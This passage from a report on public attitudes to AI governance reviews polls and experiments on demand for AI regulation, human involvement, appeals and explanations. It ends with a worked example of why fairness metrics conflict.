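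The share of people who chose laws rose by ten points between the two rounds, and changes in the survey may explain a little of that. The second round offered one more option. *How do people feel about AI?*, Modhvadia's presentation of both rounds, also notes that the first covered only Great Britain and the second the whole UK, though Northern Ireland has too few people to shift the total much. The share who chose appeals rose by six points, which suggests that people had become keener on safeguards in general. They had also become more worried, with the share concerned about AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits rising from 44% to 59%.

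Britain had no comprehensive AI law during either round of the survey, so respondents were predicting how a law would make them feel. The 72% figure is therefore not enough to establish that legal rules make people more willing to rely on AI.

### Powers and responsibility

Respondents felt even more strongly about enforcement. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators, and not only companies, to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. But when asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that people use AI safely, 58% chose an independent regulator and the same share chose the companies developing AI. People under 45 leaned towards the companies, and people over 55 towards a regulator. In the survey's first round, 41% chose a regulator, but respondents could pick only two bodies then, so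 the increase doesn't show that support has grown.

Despite the tie, the public could still trust regulators and not firms, because "responsible" can mean either doing the work of keeping a product safe or taking the blame when it isn't. Someone who holds a carmaker responsible for the brakes doesn't necessarily trust carmakers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 UK adults on the subject again in late 2025. Imogen Parker, an associate director there, reports the results in *Great (public) expectations* (2025), an opinion piece that argues for stronger regulation. In the poll, 89% said independent regulation of AI was important, 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt a harmful tool, and 82% wanted mandatory safety testing. Safety testing is a technical safeguard, and a mandate would make it a legal rule too. Most people apparently want both, as one would expect if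 they saw law as a way to secure safeguards such as testing.

### American polls in 2026

Demand for regulation is just as strong in the United States. Four polls from June to October 2026 asked about it in different ways: the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); a survey by AP-NORC (a partnership of the Associated Press and a research organisation), which Labow (2026) summarises in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*; Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and a Johns Hopkins University survey, which The Independent describes in *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026).

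| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | Should AI developers have "to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same | How important is it that the US establish "guardrails for AI systems"? | 74% very, 17% somewhat |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very |
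| Navigator Research | Americans, October | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| Johns Hopkins, in The Independent | 2,122 adults, June | Should people have a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices? | Over 73% want it |

The question on "independent safety standards", which 86% supported, combines a legal requirement, a body that the company doesn't control, and a technical standard that the software has to meet. A supporter might care about any one of these, so the result doesn't show that people prefer law to engineering.

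The day before Quinnipiac released its results, President Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves. Their executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including safety assessments by third parties, in place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The poll had no question about this arrangement, so it doesn't show whether many of the Americans who wanted independent standards would have accepted it or thought it worthless without a law behind it.

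"Guardrails" is even vaguer. Politicians use the word for laws, while engineers use it for filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers. Human control of AI can also mean a legal duty, a design feature or a general hope about the future.

The Johns Hopkins question is clearer, because it asked about a legal right. Demand for that right held across party lines and even among the people with the most positive views of AI. But people may want a human involved more than they want a law. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone on hiring, loans or parole.

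*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults by the survey company Verasight, hints that people care more about testing AI than about the government's power to block it. 89% supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review of those systems before release. Federal authority to block a risky system had 80% support. These results suggest that many people want the law to produce trustworthy information about the technology, and that a few of them don't support giving officials a veto. They don't show a preference for engineering over law, because all three measures would be legal rules.

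Many people who like AI also want more regulation of it. Navigator Research found majority support for more regulation among frequent users (62%) and people who said they love the technology (57%). Support was higher among Democrats (74%) than Republicans (61%). In surveys for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) project, 65% of respondents said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said so in June and July. That change is within the normal error of such polls.

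### Why large majorities come easily

Majorities of 80% or 90% should raise suspicion, because hardly anything in politics is that popular once people have to give something up for it, and saying yes to a pollster requires no sacrifice. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower development, but most of its respondents wanted slower development anyway, so for them it was more like a benefit. A serious drawback would be a higher price, a worse product or a delay to a medical treatment.

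People also want things that can conflict. Claims Journal notes that 69% of respondents in the same Quinnipiac poll agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China in AI, but the results don't show what they would do if safety rules made that harder. AP-NORC's respondents came a little closer to ranking what they wanted, although they could still call everything important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half called promoting innovation extremely or very important, compared with about eight in ten for human control.

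Navigator let respondents choose up to five priorities for the president and Congress. AI was chosen by 21%, up from 7% in December 2025, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. Many Americans who want more AI regulation evidently want the government to address other issues first.

Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever statement a pollster reads out. It's strongest when people haven't thought about a subject, and many haven't thought about AI regulation. Asking people to choose between opposing options reduces the bias. When Navigator asked whether people wanted more regulation or less, 66% said more. That's still a big majority, but it's 20 points below the support for safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll. The wording may account for some of the gap, though the two polls also covered different things.

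The hardest problem to correct after a poll is an option that it left out. None of the American questions in the table offered a technical safeguard without a law, so they couldn't show that people would reject one. There are hints that people wouldn't. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a UK government tracker survey, found that a risk can put people off AI less when there are clear and effective steps to mitigate it. If people cared only about the law, whether those steps worked would have mattered less to them.

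The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a campaign group's poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies for advanced AI. Mandatory safety and security standards won against every alternative, and having no regulation always lost. Agreement bias can't explain these results, because voters weren't given a single statement to agree with. But the group wants regulation and so has an interest in the result, and the outcome of a forced choice depends on how attractive the alternatives sound.

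For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults on the debate and described two approaches to regulation before asking for their judgement. This should produce more considered answers, but it also makes respondents less like ordinary voters, who get no briefing. Only 7.9% of the people approached took part.

### An experiment in seven countries

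The largest experiment on the subject made people choose between whole regulatory proposals. In December 2025, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They published the results in July 2026 as *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

Each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Before each topic came a balanced account of the benefits and risks. The proposals differed at random in three ways:

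- whether the aim was to promote innovation or to ensure public safety
- whether governments or technology companies had authority
- whether regulation was national or international.

As in other conjoint experiments, respondents had to choose the proposal they preferred from each pair. They also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Since an average proposal wins half the time, safety-first proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44%.

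People also preferred government authority to company authority, but by only about a quarter as much. The gap was roughly 3 points, or 51.5% against 48.5%. They preferred international regulation to national regulation by a similar margin. Company self-regulation was slightly less popular, but even the less popular options got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

The experiment found a much weaker preference for public rules than the polls suggest. Nine in ten people tell pollsters that governments should have powers over AI, but many people in the experiment accepted a plan that left companies in charge if they liked the rest of it. They cared most that somebody put safety first, and much less about who did it.

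This finding gives some support to the instrumental account, in which people value procedures for their results, but it is weak evidence. The contrast between "safety" and "innovation" is vivid, while the difference between a government and a technology company with regulatory authority is more abstract. A proposal that described how a company would judge its own compliance might have been far less popular. No feature described a technical safeguard, so the experiment didn't directly test views on bias correction or safety testing.

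The average also hides large differences between countries:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
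| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

People in three of the seven countries did not favour public authority. Brazilians leaned towards letting technology companies regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens become more open to private alternatives where the state is poorly equipped to govern a complicated technology. If they're right, the preference for public rules depends on whether the state looks able to enforce them.

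The result for safety in China was in the same direction as in the other countries but was too small to rule out chance. The samples were matched to each country's population by age, gender and education, but they weren't random, and people who join survey panels in India or South Africa may differ from the rest of the population in other ways.

Preferences also varied by topic. People preferred government authority over AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference between governments and companies for AI in the workplace. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that companies are the main users of AI at work, which may explain the difference. Polls about "AI" in general are therefore a weak basis for conclusions about hiring software. An applicant might want the state to control police facial recognition but be content for employers to run their own checks on recruitment tools.

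Richer and better-educated people in managerial or professional jobs preferred government authority to company authority more strongly than everyone else did, and preferred safety to innovation less strongly. Support for public authority therefore does not come only from people with little power of their own.

### Whom people would put in charge

Lundgren and Tallberg offered only governments and companies as choices. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gave 2,000 US adults a longer list and asked whom they would trust to oversee the most powerful AI systems. The options were the American government, another country's government, a private company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership between several countries, or no oversight. Respondents tended to prefer the two kinds of partnership.

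This surprised the researchers, because the same people had called American dominance in AI very important and had viewed Chinese dominance negatively. But the choice makes sense for someone who trusts nobody completely, because the members of a partnership can watch each other. "Partnership" is also a friendlier word than "government" or "company", which may have helped.

Support for international oversight seems to depend on how pollsters describe it. Americans in the seven-country experiment had no clear preference between national and international regulation. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. When Navigator Research let people name the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 21% included an international organisation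 such as the United Nations.

In the Navigator poll, 48% of Americans put independent experts from outside the government and the AI industry among their top three choices, more than any other body on the list. A new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, got 33% and AI companies got 21%, while 17% of respondents trusted none of the bodies. Two-thirds wanted more regulation, twice the share that chose a new agency. Independent experts can publish a damning report, but they can't fine anyone unless a law gives them the power. Many people seem to want laws regulating AI without the officials who usually enforce them.

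Many Americans are also unsure which level of government should take the lead on AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 52% chose the federal government, 15% preferred the states and 33% didn't know.

Sometimes people even prefer a company's rules to the government's wishes. In February 2026, the US Department of War was threatening the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use of its technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, commissioned a survey of 1,976 adults about the dispute, and most said companies should be free to set limits (*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026). When the government is the one using the AI, people may see it as the danger and the company's restrictions as a check on its power.

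### Wanting rules from people you distrust

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. But as Labow reports, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Similarly, in the British poll Parker describes, 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of British and American opinion, concludes that people trust neither technology companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own.

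These attitudes are less contradictory than they look. A tenant who distrusts both her landlord and the local council may still want a law on gas safety, because the law only has to be better than relying on the landlord's goodwill. It would let her turn to the council as well, and perhaps to a court if the council does nothing.

The seven-country survey offers some evidence that people see AI laws in the same way. After Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for other differences between respondents, people who trusted their government more were no more likely than others to agree that AI needs regulation. Left–right ideology didn't predict support either. Support was strongest among people who saw AI as risky and people who knew more about it. These are correlations, so they don't prove that worry about AI causes support for regulation. But if that support mainly reflected confidence in the state,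 trust in government should have predicted it.

Distrust also affects what kind of rules people want, since even a binding rule can look self-serving if the AI industry wrote it. Verasight found that 43% of Americans thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

This may be why the popular options so often describe a regulator, safety standards, a review or experts as "independent", which in procedural justice terms suggests neutrality. Voice seems to matter less when people choose an overseer. Half of the UK respondents in the Ada Lovelace Institute survey felt that decisions about AI didn't represent their views and values, while 27% felt that they did. Yet just 30% of people in England wanted an oversight committee with citizen involvement to be responsible for safety, compared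 with the 58% across the UK who chose an independent regulator. In Northern Ireland, 48% chose the committee, but the sample there was small.

Questions in these polls usually combine independent testing with legal force, although either can exist without the other. A law could require a company to test its own model, or a company could voluntarily have an outside laboratory test it. None of the polls included a choice between these two arrangements. Such a choice would show whether people value the tester's neutrality more than the law's backing, which would reveal more about the appeal of legal rules than another question about whether AI needs regulation.

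## Experiments that weigh procedure against accuracy

A job seeker can tell a pollster that she wants accurate screening software, an explanation, a human reviewer and a right of appeal. An employer might not offer all four, because the most accurate models can be hard to explain and human reviewers cost money. To learn how much each one matters to people, researchers have to offer them systems that are better in some ways and worse in others. The 2026 hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues did this for both accuracy and procedure. Most earlier experiments had kept accuracy fixed or had asked people to judge decisions about somebody else.

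### What job seekers chose

The 1,919 American job seekers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and three-quarters said AI had evaluated them before. Each chose eight times between two hiring systems, which varied at random in six ways.

In about a third of the systems, AI decided alone. In the others, a human made the final decision, either with a suggestion from the AI or by choosing among the applicants the AI had let through. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. It could also include any of the following: a meaningful explanation, an independent bias audit, a human re-review after a rejection (an appeal) or the option to request a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out).

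Each improvement made respondents more likely to choose a system. The table gives the average marginal component effects (AMCEs) in percentage points:

| Improvement | Effect on the chance that respondents choose the system |
|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Involving a human in the decision | 27.2 |
| Adding an appeal | 15.6 |
| Adding an opt-out | 12.9 |
| Adding an explanation | 12.8 |
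| Adding an independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Respondents cared about having a human involved roughly as much as about a system that made a third as many mistakes. These were the two largest effects, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Neither is a legal rule, since making fewer mistakes is a technical improvement and a company can put a human in charge without a law requiring it. The experiment is therefore poor support for the idea that people prefer law to engineering.

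The bias audit, a different kind of technical measure, came last, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. An audit examines how a system treats groups, so a rejected applicant can't use it to do something about her own case, as she could with an appeal or an opt-out. The label may also have hurt the audit, because respondents learned from it only that an audit was available, not whether the system had passed. A model with a stated and much reduced gap between men and women might have attracted more people than the promise of an audit.

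### Does an appeal matter more when the software makes more mistakes?

The practical purpose of an appeal is to reverse mistakes, so appeals are the best test of the instrumental account, in which procedures matter because of their results.

Suppose human reviewers reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Out of 100 qualified applicants, they would reverse 5 rejections if the software wrongly rejected 10 people, and 15 if it wrongly rejected 30. Job seekers who valued the appeal only for these reversals should value it about three times as much in the second system. The same would be true at other reversal rates, as long as both systems had the same rate.

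Adding an appeal raised the chance that respondents chose a system by 15 percentage points when the wrongful rejection rate was 10%. When the rate was three times as high, at 30%, the effect was only 0.1 points larger.

This result alone doesn't prove that nothing changed, because a small or noisy study can miss a real effect. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they declared that a change of up to 5 percentage points in either direction would count as negligible. They then calculated the range of changes compatible with the data (a 90% confidence interval) and checked whether the whole range lay between −5 and +5.

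| Feature | Change in its effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

The appeal would have passed even with a limit of 3 points. The bias audit's pass means less because its average effect was only 6.8 points, and the data can't rule out an increase of nearly half that.

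Human involvement failed the test because its value changed with the software's error rate, but the value fell where the instrumental account predicts a rise. It was worth about 29 percentage points when the software wrongly rejected 10% or 20% of qualified applicants, and 24 points at 30%. The drop isn't statistically significant in a model that uses odds instead of percentage points, so it may not be real. Either way, the results show no sign that people wanted a human more as the software got worse.

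Respondents also slightly preferred, by 3 points, a human who decides with the AI's suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has let through. Only the first human can accept someone the AI would have rejected. If that were the reason for the preference, it should have grown as wrongful rejections became more common. Wang and colleagues found no such growth, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

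### Why the value of an appeal might have held steady

Offering an appeal shows an applicant respect regardless of how many mistakes the software makes, so the relational account fits the result well, though several other explanations also fit.

One possible explanation is that applicants trust the appeal less when the software is bad. The screen showed that a human re-review was available, but not how often it succeeded. An employer that tolerates 30% wrongful rejections may not run a careful appeals process either. If its reviewers reversed only one wrongful rejection in six, they would help 5 of the 30 people, as many as reviewers who reversed half of 10. A job seeker who reasoned like this would value both appeals equally while still caring only about results.

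Wang and colleagues raise another possibility, that respondents valued the appeal as a sign of the software's quality. A company that invites complaints presumably expects to lose few of them, so respondents might have decided that the software made fewer errors than its stated rate.

Respondents may also have just counted the good features and picked the system with more of them. In that case, offering an appeal would have the same effect whatever else was on the screen, and we would learn little about why people value appeals. The opt-out results make this plausible. The option of asking for a human from the start ought to matter less when a human already makes the decision, but respondents valued it just as much then as when AI decided alone. Respondents who counted the features marked "Available" would choose this way, but so would respondents who wanted to keep AI out of their applications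 altogether.

The result therefore counts against a simple version of the instrumental account, in which people calculate correctly and believe what they read on the screen. Wang and colleagues claim no more than this. They didn't test any system that wrongly rejected fewer than 10% of qualified applicants, so the value of an appeal against nearly perfect software remains unknown.

### How many mistakes is an appeal worth?

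Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 points raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 points, or about 1.4 points for each point cut. An appeal raised it by 15.6 points, which at that rate is about the effect of cutting wrongful rejections by 11 points. A bias audit had about the same effect as cutting them by 5 points.

Wang and colleagues warn that the effects are "not marginal rates of substitution", meaning that they don't measure how much of one thing a person would give up to get another. So they don't show that job seekers would accept 11 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants in exchange for an appeal. An AMCE is an average over the whole sample. If half the respondents looked only at the appeal and the other half looked only at the error rate, dividing one average effect by the other would still produce an exchange rate, even though nobody in the sample would make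 the trade.

Respondents also saw the appeal as taking no time or effort. A real appeal takes both and may fail, so applicants might value it less after going through the process.

A conjoint experiment can measure how much accuracy people would trade for a procedure they prefer, if the researcher plans the analysis for it. Gibbons (2025), in *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, registered a plan to do this with 2,211 British adults. Respondents would choose between two programs that help social workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The programs would differ in how openly they worked, how much say the social worker had, and how many mistakes they prevented. In the scenario, for every 100 children referred to them, social workers without a program miss 10 who are at risk and needlessly investigate 10 who are safe.

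The planned statistical model, a mixed logit, estimates how strongly each feature attracts people and how much this varies from person to person. Dividing two of these strengths, written β, gives a price in accuracy:

$$\text{mistakes a person would tolerate for a safeguard} = \frac{\beta_{\text{safeguard}}}{\beta_{\text{one fewer mistake}}}$$

For example, if openness had a strength of 0.6 for someone and preventing one more mistake per 100 children had a strength of 0.2, she would accept three more mistakes per 100 children in exchange for openness.

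Gibbons planned to collect the data in July and August 2025. The registry entry, last updated that July, lists no results. Any results would still leave a gap, because participants imagine that they are choosing a program for the council, and a parent under investigation might weigh procedure against accuracy very differently.

### Earlier experiments in which accuracy came first

Some older studies seem to contradict the job seekers' attachment to procedure. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total. Interpretability here means that people can understand how an AI system reaches its decisions.

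In one of the studies, 261 Americans rated how important it was for an AI system to be explainable when it was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. The systems made decisions about vaccines, hurricane rescues, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights. The average rating was at least 3.7 out of 5 at every level of accuracy and fell only slightly as accuracy rose. This agrees with the hiring experiment, where explanations kept their value whatever the error rate.

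The results were different when people had to give up accuracy to get explanations. Another 112 Americans, and then a further 1,344, moved a slider between an AI system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Both groups leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when more was at stake. Yet higher stakes had also made people rate explanations as more important when they didn't have to give anything up for them. Someone who strongly wants an explanation for a medical decision may want a correct decision even more.

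The lean toward accuracy was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers must have favoured explanations. The design may also have favoured accuracy. A system that is "not at all accurate" is useless, however well its decisions are explained, whereas the worst software in the hiring experiment still treated 70% of qualified applicants correctly. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of "mistakes", which may have made it sound more important.

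In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) tested how much people care about equal treatment between groups, a common aim of bias correction. About 9,000 Americans chose between decision-makers who decided either which defendants to release before trial or which bank loans to grant. Each decision-maker had a rate of crimes by released defendants (or of unpaid loans) and two rates of wrongful detention (or wrongful refusal), one for white people and one for minorities. The study measured unfairness as the difference between the white and minority rates.

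In the court scenario, respondents valued closing a 20-point gap between the groups about as much as reducing wrongful detentions by 3 points in both groups. They cared more about the crime rate than about either group's wrongful detentions, and least about the gap.

When asked directly, 26% of respondents in the court scenario called fairness their top priority, while 20% chose a low rate of wrongful detention. But when they chose between decision-makers, a low rate of wrongful detention mattered more to them than fairness. A direct question can thus make people seem more attached to fairness than their choices do. Some people may support fairness in principle but sacrifice it when something else is at stake, and others may have given the answer they thought was expected.

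Respondents objected more to the wrongful detention of minority defendants than of white ones, so this result doesn't show that they were indifferent to minorities. They may also have overlooked the gap, since the screen showed the two rates but not the difference between them. But Bansak and Paulson found that people who spent longer on the survey gave the gap no more weight, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

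The finding suggests that when a company corrects a model for bias, the public may care less about a smaller gap between groups than about how many innocent or qualified people the system harms. A correction that lowers the error rate for women will probably impress people more than one that equalises the rates by making more mistakes about men.

### Choosing between a human and an algorithm

Bansak and Paulson also showed some respondents a human and an algorithm side by side. The performance figures for both came from the same ranges, so neither was better on average. People favoured the human by 7.6 percentage points in court and 4.3 points at the bank. In court, an algorithm could overcome this disadvantage if its decisions led to a crime rate 8 points lower.

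Part of the preference for humans came from beliefs about results. People who thought humans were both fairer and better at preventing crime in the real world chose the human 63% of the time, while those who thought the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Respondents evidently applied their own views of how well judges and software perform, whatever figures they were shown.

A preference of 4 to 8 points is small compared with job seekers' 27-point preference for human involvement, but the two experiments offered different things. The human replaced the algorithm in the court and bank scenarios but worked with it in the hiring experiment, so respondents there could have both the AI's analysis and a person's judgement.

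Some evidence suggests that people prefer a human to decide with help from AI. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), 1,598 people rated the fairness of decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. They rated decisions as fairest when a human used the AI's prediction as one piece of information, and least fair when AI decided alone. Decisions by a human without AI were rated in between, about the same as those by a human who mostly followed the AI's prediction. People favoured the first arrangement partly because they thought it was more accurate, which is an instrumental reason for wanting a human involved. They may overestimate its accuracy, since human reviewers often defer to the software they are supposed to check.

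People asked about decisions that affect them don't always want a human to decide. In *Worse Than Human?*, an American study from several years before the hiring experiment, Bambauer and Risch analysed 3,971 responses to four stories. The respondent was waiting for a decision about a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial, a traffic fine or a coffee-shop gift card. The researchers assigned the decision to a human or an algorithm, described how the two compared and let the respondent switch.

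When the human and the algorithm were equally fast and cheap and nobody knew how accurate either was, 65% chose the human. But when the algorithm was slightly faster or offered slightly better terms, 65% chose the algorithm, even with its accuracy still unknown. When one had a low error rate and the other a high one, at least 74% chose the more accurate one. Across all versions of the stories, 52% chose the algorithm.

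This suggests that a preference for human decision-makers can be weak and partly based on a guess about quality. But the respondents were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who may have been unusually comfortable with computers, and they tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the researchers had assigned them. The stories also didn't include an appeal, explanation or audit, so we can't tell from them whether people would also give those up for a faster or cheaper algorithm.

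*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an experiment with real money. Participants earned tokens through luck, effort and talent, and a decision-maker then redistributed the earnings within each pair. Participants could ask for an uninvolved human or for an algorithm trained on other people's decisions. More than 60% preferred the algorithm. The researchers had expected people to choose it to avoid a biased human, but it was just as popular when the human knew nothing that could cause bias.

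After seeing the decisions, participants were slightly more satisfied with those made by humans, regardless of how the money had been divided. So the decision-maker people choose beforehand isn't necessarily the one whose decisions they like best. Wang and colleagues measured only people's preferences beforehand, because none of their respondents received a decision.

### Why a British survey seems to disagree

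In the late-2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 62% of people in the UK thought an explanation should always accompany an AI decision, and 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation. The researchers concluded that the public strongly prefers explanations to accuracy, the reverse of what Nussberger and colleagues had found.

Much of the disagreement comes from the answers people could choose from. Respondents were told that AI systems are often meant to be faster and more accurate than humans but can't always explain their decisions. The survey gave no figures for how much accuracy might be lost by requiring an explanation. One answer, chosen by 37% of people, was that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. The 62% appears to include these people. If so, only about 25% wanted AI to make decisions on condition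 that it always explained them.

The 37% were rejecting the trade-off. Someone who chose this answer may believe that a human would be accurate and also give reasons, in which case they haven't agreed to sacrifice anything. Nussberger and colleagues used a slider that didn't allow participants to reject the trade-off. Everyone had to give up accuracy to get explanations, and at the far end they had to give up an absurdly large amount.

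The answers also varied by age. People aged 18 to 34 most often said that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it reduces accuracy, while those aged 55 and over most often said that humans should decide.

The purpose of the decision matters too, and the survey question didn't specify one. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of purpose with two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear from experts and discuss a question before they vote. The juries, with 18 members each, met in England for five days in 2019. They considered three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation, the second was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

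| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

This pattern seems to depend on whether an explanation would be useful. A rejected job applicant can use one to do better next time, and an explanation can help people spot a biased system. A patient with a matching kidney has less need of one. As one group of jurors put it, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". High stakes alone can't explain the pattern, since prison is a serious matter too.

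With only 36 jurors, the percentages are rough. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment, with 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors choosing the middle option and the Manchester jurors splitting evenly between all three. But the British survey found a similar pattern when it asked about specific uses of AI. 54% of people were concerned about a lack of transparency in decisions on loans and welfare benefits, compared with 41% for cancer scans. Someone thinking of a benefits office when she answered the general question would have had more reason to insist on an explanation than someone thinking of a hospital.

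### Judging for oneself or for others

The studies also put people in different positions. The job seekers were the subjects of the decisions, while the people in Bansak and Paulson's experiment observed decisions about others.

An observer has reasons to put results first. In the court scenario, the crime rate influenced choices most, and any member of the public could be the victim of a crime. A defendant waiting in a cell would be unlikely to rank a judge's qualities in the same order. She would care a great deal about being wrongly detained and what she could do about it. An appeal is useful to her, but an observer may see it as a source of cost and delay.

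This can't be the whole explanation, because many decision subjects were happy with an algorithm in the studies by Bambauer and Risch and by Chugunova and Luhan. Some had little at stake, such as a coffee-shop gift card, but others imagined waiting for a bank loan or a place in a clinical trial. But none of them had to give up an appeal to get the algorithm. Wang and colleagues had no group of observers, and the studies differ in wording, sampling and the range of accuracy on offer, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of being a decision subject. A cleaner test would show everyone the same pairs of hiring systems and randomly assign half the participants to choose for themselves and half to choose for strangers.

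Their respondents also had more freedom than most people affected by such decisions, because they could always choose the other system. Real applicants often have to accept whatever the employer uses. On average, the respondents rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.2 out of 5, but their belief that employers have the right to decide this way at 2.9. About 8% doubted that right and intended to apply anyway. An employer that measured acceptance of its software by counting applications would count them as satisfied.

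## How people respond to technical fairness and safety information

The job seekers in the hiring experiment learned only that a bias audit was available, and the audit attracted them less than any other feature. An employer could also tell applicants how often its software wrongly rejects men and women, or what an outside laboratory found when it tested the model. If people undervalue technical safeguards because they know too little about them, such details should increase trust. Researchers have tried giving people fairness metrics, certificates, mathematical proofs and plain lists of precautions, but most of these did little to increase trust.

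### Why a fairness metric can't settle a dispute

Suppose a tax office uses AI to flag returns that probably contain errors, and everyone it flags faces a long inspection. The model processes returns from 100 self-employed people, 50 of whom made an error, and 100 employees, 20 of whom made one.

| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with an error | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Errors that the model finds | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
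| Flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct returns that the model wrongly flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The tax office can truthfully say that its model is equally good at finding errors among employees and self-employed people, and that its flags are equally reliable for both. But a self-employed woman who filled in her return correctly was still four times as likely to face an inspection as an employee who did the same.

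The conflict follows from arithmetic:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the group whose returns contain an error, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of those errors that the model finds, and PPV (the positive predictive value) is the share of its flags that are right. FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of correct returns that it flags. The formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the self-employed and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for employees. If TPR and PPV are the same for both groups but $p$ isn't, FPR has to differ, unless the model finds no errors or never flags a correct return.

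The tax office could equalise the false positive rates, but only by making another measure unequal. It could flag employees more readily, until it wrongly flagged 16 of their 80 correct returns (20%) while still finding 16 errors. Half of its flags on employees would then be wrong, and 12 more honest employees would face inspections, with no benefit to the self-employed. Or it could flag the self-employed less readily, until it wrongly flagged only 5% of their correct returns. If 80% of its flags on them were still right, it would find 10 of their 50 errors.

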